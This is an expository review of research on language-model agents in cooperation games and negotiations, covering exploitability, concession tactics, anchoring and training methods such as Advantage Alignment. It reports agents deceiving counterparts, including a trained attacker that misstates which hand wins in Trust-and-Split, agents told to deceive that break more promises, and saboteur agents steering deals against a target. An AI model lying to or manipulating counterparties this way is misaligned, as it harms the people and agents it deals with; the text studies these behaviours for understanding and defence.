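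In the same study, Affonso concludes that a model's tendency to cooperate in a dilemma is independent of its tendency to concede in a bargain. In one game, each side demands a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than the sum. Models that played one another demanded between 32% and 51%, and their demands did not vary with their cooperation rates. This result fits the earlier finding that a model can disclose its limit without conceding beyond it. However, the evidence is limited because only the cheaper models played one another, and Affonso also reports that Anthropic's cooperative models demanded less than OpenAI's newest ones.

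Other experiments from 2026 still find models that cooperate whatever happens. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with open-weight models when playing with either a fixed partner or changing partners. People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner but only 28.5% with changing ones, who can't repay a favour or punish a defection later. None of the models reacted as strongly. With changing partners, Gemma's cooperation rate fell from 93% to 88% and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions, so a defector who moves from partner to partner could exploit it indefinitely.

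Published studies of the prisoner's dilemma put human cooperation between 20% and 50%, according to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026). None of the models tested fell in that range. Each cooperated either far more than people do or not at all. In a repeated public goods game, people typically contribute less as the rounds pass. A simulated conditional cooperator also cut its contributions, from 48% of its endowment to 7%, but only one of the eleven models with complete data reduced its contributions. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start.

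Knowing which model is playing does not reliably predict whether it will cooperate. LLaMA 3.3 70B rarely cooperated in Affonso's games, yet it contributed nearly everything in the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), it cooperated in 100% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, both when given no history and when given the last 80 rounds. In another dilemma from that study, Llama 4 Scout's behaviour varied erratically with the amount of history provided. It always cooperated when given no history, almost never when given one round, nearly always when given three, and never when given five.

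A high *cooperation rate* can also reflect modest contributions. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Claude scored 100% while contributing 10 of its 20 tokens. Qwen scored 0% and broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises to contribute. Particular models are too cooperative in particular set-ups, but this is not true of AI agents in general. Results vary widely, and the CoopEval benchmark found that recent models defect in one-shot dilemmas.

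### Contributing out of habit

An agent can also look cooperative because it falls back on an equal split without considering the stakes. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a game about a shared danger. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 of them into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, every player loses all its remaining units with probability p. If everyone pays the *fair share* of 20 units, or 2 per round, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so paying the fair share is better for the group only if p is above one half.

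Four of the five models contributed about the fair share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk, p, was zero and a contribution helped nobody. Huynh and colleagues then reworded the prompt neutrally and told the model that only its own final payoff mattered. In a separate test, they placed each model in a group with five scripted partners who never contributed. This put the target out of reach, which could be proved from the recorded contributions after six or seven rounds. The table shows the average number of units contributed per game.

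| Model | Zero risk | Zero risk, selfish goal stated | After the target was provably out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 11.1 |

One sentence about the goal removed most of the pointless generosity from Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite, but it hardly affected Grok 4.20. Knowing what pays didn't guarantee acting on it, either. Three of the models usually gave the right answer when asked which strategy earned more at a given risk, and then went on paying the same amount at low and high risk. (They had to add up the pool themselves, so arithmetic errors may explain some of the late payments.)

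Every other model earned more than Grok when the two played in the same group, though none was instructed to profit from it. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units, about half the fair share, when grouped with five Grok agents, because Grok's contributions would cover the target anyway. Grok 4.20 ran without reasoning here, and the prompt in these mixed games said that the group "must" reach the target, so the result may not carry over to Grok as people deploy it.

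An agent can pay less than the others without exploiting them. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. When its five partners paid the fair share, the pool ended at 118, 2 units short of the target. At p = 0.9, Qwen kept 2.2 units on average and each partner kept 2.0, whereas one more payment from Qwen would have left everyone with 20. Groups of five Gemini Flash-Lite agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in 11 of 30 games, while groups made up entirely of Gemini agents always reached it.

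Whether such behaviour spreads depends on the population, as it did for extortion. Huynh and colleagues simulated owners who copy whichever model earns more. With six agents, selection favoured Qwen because it did slightly better than its neighbours. With 30 agents meeting in random groups, selection favoured Gemini Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

### Fisheries and other commons

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced *GovSim*, a simulation in which agents take from a shared resource rather than contribute to one. They manage a fishing lake, a pasture, or polluting factories. In the fishery, each agent privately chooses its catch for the month and then discusses it with the others. The remaining fish reproduce unless too few are left. According to *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a game lasts at most 12 months and ends early if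 the resource collapses. The scores measure how long the resource lasts, the group's total catch, how often agents overuse the resource, and how equally they share it.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups in the original study destroyed the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to the models being unable to reason about the long-term effects of their catches. The *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes one way to help them, which is to add a sentence to the prompt stating the largest catch everyone can take without shrinking next month's stock.

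This kind of collapse can happen without exploitation. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after the catch doubles by the next month, up to 100 again. Five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month forever. If one takes 30 and the others still take 10, only 30 tonnes remain and the lake recovers to just 60. The greedy agent soon ruins its own income along with everyone else's. If the other four instead cut their catches to 5 tonnes, the total stays at 50 and the lake refills every month. Over a year, the greedy agent catches 360 tonnes and each of the others catches 60, whereas equal shares would have given each agent 120. In a commons, then, the exploitable agent is the one that cuts its own use to save the resource when another takes too much.

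GovSim results provide little evidence about this danger because the agents in a game are normally copies of one model. *Relational Priors* used a single model per team, partly because differences in capability alone might lead to exploitation. To test for the danger, an experimenter would have to add one persistently greedy agent to the fishing game and see whether the others reduced their catch to accommodate it.

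Groups can also make rules against overfishing. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five GovSim agents wrote laws as short computer programs and voted on them. The laws could expel an agent or fine it for an excessive catch. In the harshest condition, where fishing alone could not keep all five alive, the agents readily drafted laws that would remove members to save the rest, but almost always voted these laws down. The votes don't show that a greedy agent would escape punishment, because sacrificing an innocent member is a harder choice than expelling a cheat.

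### Dividing hats, books and balls

Models that start out cooperative may stop cooperating when developers train them to maximise their own scores. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained small open-weight models by reinforcement learning, which makes a move more likely if it led to a higher score. They first used the standard approach, in which each agent maximises its own score and treats the other player as part of the environment. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up defecting.

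The researchers then used a game of dividing ten hats, ten books and ten balls. In each round, both agents see what each kind of item is worth to each of them, either 1 or 10 points apiece. At least one kind is worth different amounts to the two agents, but the total value is the same for both. Each agent then states how many of each kind it wants. If agents a and b ask for p_a and p_b of the q = 10 hats, agent a receives

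q · p_a / max(q, p_a + p_b).

Each agent gets what it asked for if there are enough hats. Otherwise the game divides the hats in proportion to the requests, so two agents that each ask for all ten get five apiece. Unlike in ordinary bargaining, no agent can refuse a deal.

A fixed cooperator asks for all ten items of a type if it values them more than the other agent does, none if it values them less, and five if the values are equal. A fixed defector always asks for ten. Suppose hats are worth 10 points each to the cooperator and 1 to the defector, books are the reverse, and balls are worth 1 to both. Both agents ask for all ten hats and get five each, worth 50 points to the cooperator and 5 to the defector. The defector gets all the books, worth 100 points. The cooperator asks for five balls and the defector asks for ten, so the cooperator gets 3.3 points and the defector 6.7. In total,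 the cooperator gets 53.3 points and the defector 111.7.

The other possibility is that each agent has two high-value items, and one of these items is worth 10 to both agents. Six arrangements of values fit each possibility, so the two are equally likely and the expected score is the average of their scores.

| Points per round | One high-value item each | Two high-value items each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
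| Both cooperate | 105 each | 150 each | 127.5 each |
| Cooperator against defector | 53.3 to 111.7 | 83.3 to 171.7 | 68.3 to 141.7 |
| Both defect | 60 each | 105 each | 82.5 each |

An agent that defects against a cooperator scores 14.2 points more than if it had cooperated, and the cooperator scores 59.2 points less. Their combined score falls by 45 points because the defector takes items it barely values from an agent that values them highly.

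Because defection gains so little, retaliation easily deters it. Under the formulas for tit-for-tat, cooperation is the best response once the discount factor reaches 14.2/59.2, or about 0.24, compared with 2/3 in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Yet agents that trained only on their own scores learned to ask for everything. A likely reason is that neither agent retaliated at the start, so greed immediately raised an agent's score and training reinforced it.

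### False claims about the rules

In a second resource-division game, *Trust-and-Split*, two agents divide ten coins, and each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. The agents exchange messages, both state how many coins they want, and the game then reveals the hands. Honest agents can give all the coins to whoever values them more, so each averages 50 points as the hands change. If both always ask for ten coins, each averages 27.5.

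Agents trained on the sum of both scores learned to cooperate and earned 49.9 points with each other. Against agents trained only on their own score, they earned 17.5, while the defectors earned 50.6. Compared with mutual cooperation, the defectors gained only 0.7 points, while the cooperators lost 32.4. By the split rule alone, an honest agent that never retaliated would have averaged 25 against a constant defector, 7.5 more than the trained cooperators earned.

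To test whether larger models are also vulnerable, Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B whose parameters stayed fixed. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to earn more at the larger one's expense, and the gap kept growing. Training an attacker against a fixed target is also a general way to approximate a best response to that target.

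One of the attacker's tactics was to misstate the rules. In one example, GPT-OSS held rock and the attacker held scissors, so each coin was worth 10 points to GPT-OSS. The attacker claimed that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS should therefore ask for less, and GPT-OSS went along with it. If a target gave up all ten coins in that position, it would lose 100 points and the attacker would gain 10. In one conversation of this kind, GPT-OSS reasoned only about arithmetic and did not consider whether the other agent might be lying.

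GPT-OSS ran at its low reasoning setting and might have caught such a simple lie with more deliberation. The attack also needed many practice games against the same frozen target, which a marketplace could detect or limit. Still, the target could have caught the lie without any private information, since it is common knowledge that rock beats scissors.

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort. The attacker started to profit after roughly 150 steps and again misrepresented which hand wins. This was a single training run, so it can't show how reliably the attack works. But GPT-5 nano was also the least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models, so the run does show that an agent can defect in nearly every round of a prisoner's dilemma and still give up coins to a counterpart that makes a false claim.

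### Training agents to reciprocate

*Opponent shaping* is a family of training methods for agents whose counterparts are also learning. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains that these methods take into account how an agent's current moves affect what the other player does later. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead treats the other player's behaviour as a fixed part of the world. The first opponent-shaping method, LOLA (2018), learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

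Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, proposed a cheaper method, which Piche and colleagues adapted to language models. It relies on the *advantage* of a move, meaning how much better the agent did after that move than it would have on average. Ordinary training makes agent 1's move in round t more or less likely according to its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment replaces this with

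A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), where the sum covers all earlier rounds k.

- A₁(t) keeps the agent interested in its own score.
- A₂(t) is the advantage of the same round for agent 2, so it records whether the move helped or hurt the counterpart.
- The sum adds up how well agent 1 has done so far. The factor γ, which lies below 1, gives recent rounds more weight.
- β sets how strongly all this counts. At β = 0, only ordinary training remains.

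The sum tracks how the relationship has gone. Multiplying it by A₂(t) pushes the agent's moves in one of two directions.

| Agent 1's earlier results | Moves that help agent 2 | Moves that hurt agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better than average | More likely | Less likely |
| Worse than average | Less likely | More likely |

Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and leaving the hats to agent 2 has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +2 for agent 2. If agent 1's only earlier round had an advantage of +2, the sum is 1.8 and the extra term is 0.9 × 2 × 1.8, or about 3.2. The generous move then gets a total of about 2.2, so training makes that move more likely. If the earlier round had an advantage of −2, the total is about −4.2 and training makes the same move less likely. The formula therefore favours something close to tit-for-tat, even though nobody programs that strategy into the agent.

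The formula doesn't account for why agent 1 did badly, so bad luck could look like a defection. To reduce this problem, Piche and colleagues compared games in groups with identical random draws. An agent's advantage was its score minus the average score in the group's other games, which cancels out the luck of the draws. They also made each agent play against older versions of itself in about half its games, so that it wouldn't learn to deal only with its latest copy.

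The results below are average points per round for Qwen-2.5-7B agents trained with Advantage Alignment. In the coin game, the cooperators and defectors are the trained agents that faced each other earlier.

| Counterpart | Items: agent / counterpart | Coins: agent / counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Another Advantage Alignment agent | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Cooperator | 134 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
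| Defector | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |

The agents lost little against defectors. In the item game, a player that always asked for everything would have earned 82.5 points, only half a point more than the agents did. When they played each other, the agents reached about 86% of the best possible total. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in either division game.

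A more demanding test involved freezing an Advantage Alignment agent in the coin game and training a new agent to earn as much as possible against it. The new agent failed to exploit it and ended up cooperating, because that earned more. GPT-OSS had failed a similar test, but the comparison favours the smaller Advantage Alignment agent, which had practised the coin game while GPT-OSS had not. The result shows that training can protect an agent in a game it has practised, but not whether that protection extends to a new game or a more capable attacker.

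Removing the extra term brought back greedy behaviour in all three games, so the other changes to training can't explain the cooperation. Setting β too high let agents increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

The method is not yet reliable. In each division game, two of the eight training runs settled on greedy play, and one run in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. When the researchers applied the same settings to another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model produced malformed text. Training also requires the counterpart's advantages, though the finished agent doesn't, so a firm couldn't train this way against a rival's agent unless the rival shared its scores.

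Advantage Alignment agents also exploit unconditional cooperators. In the item game, the fixed cooperator earned 102.7 points against them, 24.8 less than under mutual cooperation. The two greedy runs may account for more than half of this loss. If the agents in those runs always defected and those in the other six cooperated fully, the cooperator would average about 113 points. The remaining loss suggests that some of the otherwise cooperative agents also took more than their share. Theory predicts that agents will do this to a target that never retaliates.

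All of these games had two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies* gives a version of the formula for larger groups, which adds one term for each counterpart. In a group, though, it is harder to retaliate against only the player who defected. An agent that responds to one greedy fisher by catching all the remaining fish also punishes the three that held back.

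## Exploitation in negotiation over price and terms

In the item and coin games, every round ended with some division, however greedy the requests. In a price negotiation, either side can refuse a deal and leave both with nothing. A counterpart can threaten to refuse in order to push an agent towards its reservation value, but it loses its own surplus if it carries out the threat.

Suppose a buyer values a machine at 100 and the seller's cost is 60. The buyer opens at 60, the seller opens at 100, and each concedes 4 per round. Their offers meet at 80 after five rounds, which gives each side a surplus of 20. Now suppose the seller drops to 96 and stays there while the buyer keeps conceding 4 per round. After nine rounds the buyer offers 96, which gives the buyer a surplus of 4 and the seller 36. If both sides stop conceding before their offers meet, there is no deal and each forgoes the 20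 it could have had.

Walking away from 96 isn't obviously right either, since a gain of 4 is better than nothing. If holding out brings a price of 80 with probability p and no deal otherwise, the buyer's average gain is 20p, which beats 4 only if p is above 20%. The seller faces a similar gamble when it holds at 96, unless it knows that the buyer always concedes.

### Early and late concessions

Researchers were building negotiating programs long before language models. In 1998, Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nick Jennings described several families of tactics for them in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*. Under a *time-dependent tactic*, an agent's offer depends only on how much of the available time has passed. In a simple version, an agent that opens at price s, has reservation value r and must finish by round T offers this price in round t:

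s + (r − s) · (t/T)^(1/β)

A buyer's offers rise because r is above s, and a seller's fall because r is below s. The parameter β controls how quickly an agent concedes. With β = 1 and ten rounds, the buyer of the machine concedes 4 every round. An agent with β above 1, called a *conceder*, makes most of its concessions early. An agent with β below 1 stays near its opening offer until shortly before the deadline. This tactic is called *Boulware*, after a General Electric executive known for making one offer and refusing to haggle.

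The next table uses β = 2 for an early conceder and β = 1/2 for a late one. It shows where the offers for the machine would cross if both sides could adjust them continuously.

| Buyer | Seller | Round in which offers cross | Price | Buyer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 2.5 | 80 | 20 |
| Steady | Steady | 5 | 80 | 20 |
| Late | Late | 7.1 | 80 | 20 |
| Steady | Late | 6.2 | 84.7 | 15.3 |
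| Early | Late | 5.2 | 89.0 | 11.0 |

Whoever concedes later gets the better price. Two late conceders still split the surplus equally, but they take almost three times as long as two early ones, and the delay matters if talks can collapse. Suppose each round carries a 5% chance that the negotiation ends without a deal. The average surplus of the agent in each row is then:

| | Counterpart concedes early | Counterpart concedes late |
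|---|---|---|
| Concedes early | 17.6 | 8.4 |
| Concedes late | 22.1 | 13.9 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by conceding late, whatever its counterpart does, but both do worse if they both concede late than if they both concede early. An agent that always concedes early is an unconditional cooperator in this game.

Faratin and colleagues also described tactics that imitate the counterpart, as tit-for-tat does. A buyer that matches the seller's last concession would rise from 60 to 64 when the seller drops from 100 to 96, then stop when the seller stops. The buyer avoids paying 96, but it gets no deal unless the seller concedes again.

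Developers still use Faratin's theory. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes an agent that negotiates freight rates, in which a fixed program based on the theory computes every number. If the agent includes a language model, the model only writes the messages.

### Language models against fixed tactics

When a language model chooses its own offers, its result depends heavily on how its counterpart concedes. In *Strategic Tool Enhanced AI Agent for Multi-Issue Negotiation (Student Abstract)*, Kitashima, Higa and Fujita (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini negotiate packages of six issues with five options each. Each side had up to 80 turns and could score from 0 to 1. In a second condition, o4-mini had to consult a tool that computed offers under five classic tactics, three time-dependent and two based on tit-for-tat. The table shows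 o4-mini's average score over ten negotiations with each of six opponents, and its average over all nine opponents in the study.

| Opponent | o4-mini alone | o4-mini with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Early conceder | 0.857 | 0.879 |
| Steady conceder | 0.623 | 0.628 |
| Late conceder | 0.336 | 0.396 |
| Tit-for-tat (one variant) | 0.744 | 0.942 |
| HardHeaded | 0.187 | 0.233 |
| AgentGG | 0.376 | 0.628 |
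| All nine opponents | 0.542 | 0.628 |

A low score against a late conceder doesn't prove that o4-mini bargained badly, because any agent gets less from a tough opponent than from a soft one. Comparing its scores with and without the tool gives a better idea of how much more it could have gained. The tool raised the score against the late conceder by only 0.06, and most of the overall gain came from more responsive opponents. Kitashima and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer premature concessions and less excessive stubbornness. The agent still needs a capable model, however, since GPT-4.1 mini averaged only 0.422 with the tool.

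*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* (2026) tests language models against rational and adversarial opponents in auctions, markets and public goods games. The games are simple enough for researchers to calculate the Nash equilibrium and compare the models' results with it. The models conceded too much, gave in to anchoring and strategic pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games. However, groups of GPT-4o agents earned far more by contributing in the public goods game than they would have in equilibrium. Because departing from equilibrium isn't always a loss, the results against adversarial opponents are more relevant to exploitation.

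Some models concede too readily, but others hold firm. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with small OpenAI models in a negotiation where the seller's lowest acceptable price was $225,000. On an index of how firmly each negotiator held its position between concessions, people scored between 0.64 and 0.72. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, so it conceded almost continuously, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller and was more rigid than the people.

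### Opening offers and deadlines

*Anchoring* is the influence of an initial number on later judgements. In the machine example, suppose the seller opens at 120 instead of 100 and both sides still concede 4 per round. The offers meet at 90 rather than 80, so the seller gains half of whatever it adds to its opening demand. Opening at 140 would raise the price to 100 and leave the buyer with no surplus. The seller can exploit the buyer this way even though the buyer concedes no faster than the seller.

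In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over several attributes and found that opening offers largely determined the final deals. They told some agents what the other side valued. These agents understood the preferences early and accurately but didn't reliably get better deals. They offered things the counterpart wanted without asking for something valuable in return. A counterpart that opens with a bold offer may therefore gain more than one that has carefully studied the target's preferences.

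An agent's own opening offer can also help it. In *LLM Rationalis?*, every model buyer opened at the seller's $225,000 floor, while people opened near the middle of the bargaining range. The study treats this as a failure to judge how much room there was to bargain, but a tough buyer would open in the same place. People settled at about $230,000 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500, which was better for the buyer. A bold opening protects an agent against an equally bold counterpart, provided that the agent doesn't then concede faster than the counterpart does.

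An invented deadline instead changes the T in the concession formula. Suppose the buyer of the machine has ten rounds but believes it has five. It then concedes 8 per round, and if the seller concedes 4, they meet at about 86.7. The false deadline costs the buyer a third of its surplus, even though every offer stays within its limit.

There is little evidence that false deadlines work on language models. Liu's false deadlines had no measurable effect on how often agents breached their duties, but an agent could concede too quickly without breaching any. A better test would keep the counterpart's concessions the same and compare the price with and without the false deadline. A program like the freight agent's can take its deadline from its owner's schedule rather than from the conversation, but it may still need to respond when a counterpart really is about to leave.

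### False claims and disclosed limits

A buyer who wants to split the gains from a trade equally needs to know the seller's cost, which only the seller knows. Suppose the buyer values the item at 100. If the seller truthfully reports a cost of 60, an equal split gives a price of 80. If the seller instead claims a cost of 90 and the buyer believes it, the price is 95. The buyer then gains 5 instead of 20 and thinks that both sides gained equally.

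This kind of lie is harder to catch than the false rules in *Trust-and-Split*, where GPT-OSS could have worked out which hand won. A buyer can't work out a stranger's costs, but it may be able to compare other sellers' quotes. It can also base its offers on its own outside option, which the seller's claim doesn't change.

Sellers can also lose out by disclosing a limit, as the camera buyer did. In *LLM Rationalis?*, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often revealed their reservation prices early when selling, although their instructions prohibited it.

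How often agents reveal confidential information in a negotiation varies widely by model. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues gave six agents secret scores for the options in a construction project and told the agents not to reveal them. GPT-3.5 mentioned its scores in 25% of its public answers and Llama 2 70B in 22%, compared with 2% for Llama 3 70B and none for GPT-4.

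Some agents leak secrets through formatting errors. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the negotiation game, in which each model wrote its private reasoning and its public answer in one text, separated by tags. Missing or misplaced tags could send the private reasoning to every other party. These errors affected 38.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 45.8% of Qwen 2.5 7B's, but none from Llama 3.3 70B or GPT-4o Mini. Developers can prevent such leaks by having the model produce its private notes and its message in separate steps.

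### Appeals to being cooperative

Counterparts can also appeal to an agent's wish to be fair, kind or easy to deal with, often by proposing to split the difference. This favours whichever side has conceded less, even though it sounds even-handed. If the buyer has reached 80 while the seller is still at 96, the midpoint is 88. If the buyer offers 88, a seller that stays at 96 can ask to split the difference again and get 92.

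*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes agents' tendency to concede too early and to anchor on whatever looks fair. Its agents did better under a structured protocol than when they negotiated in open conversation. A protocol can limit how much an appeal affects the numbers, for instance by requiring each side to submit a price.

Sympathy can have a similar effect. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, found that agents earned more when they insulted the other side or pretended to be desperate. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession* puts the gain from tactics such as feigned desperation at 20%. In theory, admitting to desperation should backfire, because a desperate counterpart has a poor outside option and would accept less. But the target models responded as a sympathetic person might. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less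 susceptible.

*Anchor-and-Resume Concession* cites supply-chain research in which language models bargained much as people do but were more inclined to agree. This made the deals more efficient overall but less equal. The tendency to agree helps both sides when talks would otherwise break down for no good reason, but a counterpart who knows about it can take advantage by asking for more.

### Greedy players and saboteurs

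With more than two parties, a greedy agent can take value from several others at once or destroy a deal that they all wanted. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested both in their construction game. Six parties negotiated over five issues, with 720 possible deals. Each party could score up to 100 points and had a secret minimum score. After 24 rounds, a leading party proposed the final deal, which passed if it met the minimums of at least five parties, including the leader and a funder with a veto.

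In the basic version, all six agents had instructions to compromise. The researchers then told one or two of them to maximise their own scores, or told one to sabotage the negotiation. The table shows how often GPT-4 agents reached a valid deal, with 20 runs per experiment.

| Agents in the game | Valid final deals |
|---|---|
| All compromising | 81% |
| One greedy party (not the leader) | 57% |
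| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% |
| Greedy leader | 27% |
| Saboteur that chose its own target | 63% |
| Saboteur with an assigned target | 58% |

The saboteur tried to isolate one party by promoting deals that this party would oppose but the others might accept. This worked best when the saboteur's preferences matched those of the leader and the funder, because the three then formed a powerful coalition. When the saboteur was assigned a target, that target scored lower in the final deals. When it chose its own target, the other agents often repeated the majority's position instead of following the saboteur, which is some evidence that they resisted.

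In some games, the compromising leader's final proposal gave the greedy party too much, at the expense of the other parties or the leader itself. The leader didn't know that the greedy party had different instructions, so it may have taken the demands as evidence of strong needs.

The low success rate with a greedy leader is partly due to the rules. García and colleagues point out that only the leader can propose the final deal, and the other parties' votes are automatic. They can't accept a deal below their minimum, so the leader gains nothing by holding firm and fails if it asks for too much. García and colleagues also found that, in many scenarios, a single agent reasoning from the public description did about as well as six agents that talked. The number of valid deals is therefore a crude measure of negotiating skill, and the scores in the final deals are better evidence of exploitation.

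### Accepting too readily

In a newer experiment, *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues pitted people against recent models in a four-player game for territory on a map. Each player had a secret objective to control two regions that didn't border each other, and the first to reach their objective won. Once per turn, a player could open a private conversation and propose a deal, such as a truce or a gift of troops, but players didn't have to keep their promises.

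Forty people played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to language models drawn at random from a pool of six that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, on its own.

| | People | Average of the model pool | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
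| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.063 | 0.382 | 0.519 |
| Promises kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

The models accepted more first offers than people did, although the gap for the average model fell just short of statistical significance. The gap was much clearer for Gemini, which accepted the most first offers and promised the most help but still won about as often as people. An agent may lose little by agreeing quickly to a deal that isn't binding, and it can gain time or goodwill. The acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of exploitability unless researchers also check what the agent gave away.

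O'Neill and colleagues then changed the models' instructions, which gives better evidence about cause. Across 162 starting positions, the average agent won 22.2% of games. When told to propose deals more favourable to itself, it won 30.9%. It accepted first offers less often (51.5% instead of 68.5%) but still closed about 95% of its negotiations. The unmodified opponents evidently could concede more, and did when asked. Bargaining harder with them didn't carry the usual risk of losing the deal, though it might with people or equally tough agents.

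Two other instructions worked about as well. Agents told to seek more help from others also won 30.9% of their games, and those told to deceive when necessary won 32.7% but kept fewer of their promises. Agents that couldn't negotiate at all won only 12.3%, so refusing to deal with anyone is a bad defence.

A party to a deal may not receive everything it was promised. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulated six countries that bargained over tariffs and shares of one another's trade. The simulation checked each agreement, worked out how much the exporter could deliver, and updated the countries' economies. An exporter with 80 units might promise 60 to one country and 40 to another. If both have equal priority, they receive 48 and 32, even though the first country may have cut its tariffs in return for 60.

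The researchers compared five types of agent, three of which used the language model GPT-4o-mini. The economic score combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and progress towards supply targets.

| Agent | Proposals agreed | Final economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model with step-by-step reasoning | 75% | 57.1 |
| The same, with memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
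| Adaptive agent that learns from past deliveries | 85% | 68.8 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate doesn't reliably indicate the value of the deals. The table supports this only in part, because the agents with more agreements also had higher scores. The stronger evidence is that scores didn't rise in proportion to agreement rates. Going from fixed rules to a language model more than doubled the agreement rate and raised the score by 10.2 points, while the adaptive agent scored 8.6 points more than the agent with memory with an agreement rate only 5 percentage points higher. No country in the experiment deliberately promised goods that it couldn't deliver, but a dishonest exporter could, and an agent that counts a signed deal as success would be slow to notice.

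### When a cooperative manner earns more

In some experiments, models have the opposite problem and agree too rarely. In *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, Jiang and Akçakır (2025) had models role-play negotiations in which each side had an outside option. Without an explicit instruction to cooperate, the models' success rate was 50–80% lower than with one, and 50–60% lower than that of people in earlier studies. Giving the models an agreeable personality made little difference. An owner who removes every cooperative instruction to make an agent tougher may therefore lose more from failed deals than a greedy counterpart would have taken.

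*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, describes the largest test of how an agent's manner affects its results. In an international competition, people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then played well over 100,000 negotiations against one another. Warm agents reached more deals, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. These are only correlations. Entrants wrote whole prompts, so those who wrote warm ones may also have given better advice about when to concede.

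The two findings are compatible because an agent's average surplus per negotiation is its chance of reaching a deal multiplied by its average surplus per deal. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal for the machine in 90% of its negotiations and keeps an average of 18 per deal, while a dominant agent reaches a deal in 60% and keeps 24. The warm agent earns an average of 16.2 per negotiation and the dominant agent 14.4. If the dominant agent's deal rate rose to 70%, it would earn 16.8, more than the warm agent. Warmth is therefore more useful when talks often break down and less useful against counterparts that agree to almost anything, such as the unmodified models in *Cooperate to Compete*.

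A cooperative manner can also help when the negotiation covers more than price. Suppose fast delivery of the machine is worth 15 to the buyer and costs the seller 5. Including it raises the total surplus from 40 to 50. A buyer that gets 45% of 50 has 22.5, more than the 20 it would get from an even split of 40. The two sides will find this trade only if they talk about what they want, so an agent that reveals nothing may miss it. An agent can say it wants fast delivery without saying how much it would pay.

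An agent can be polite, explain its reasons and still hold its price at 80. The danger comes when a model treats a friendly tone and a lower price as the same thing. The competition's results don't separate tone from price.

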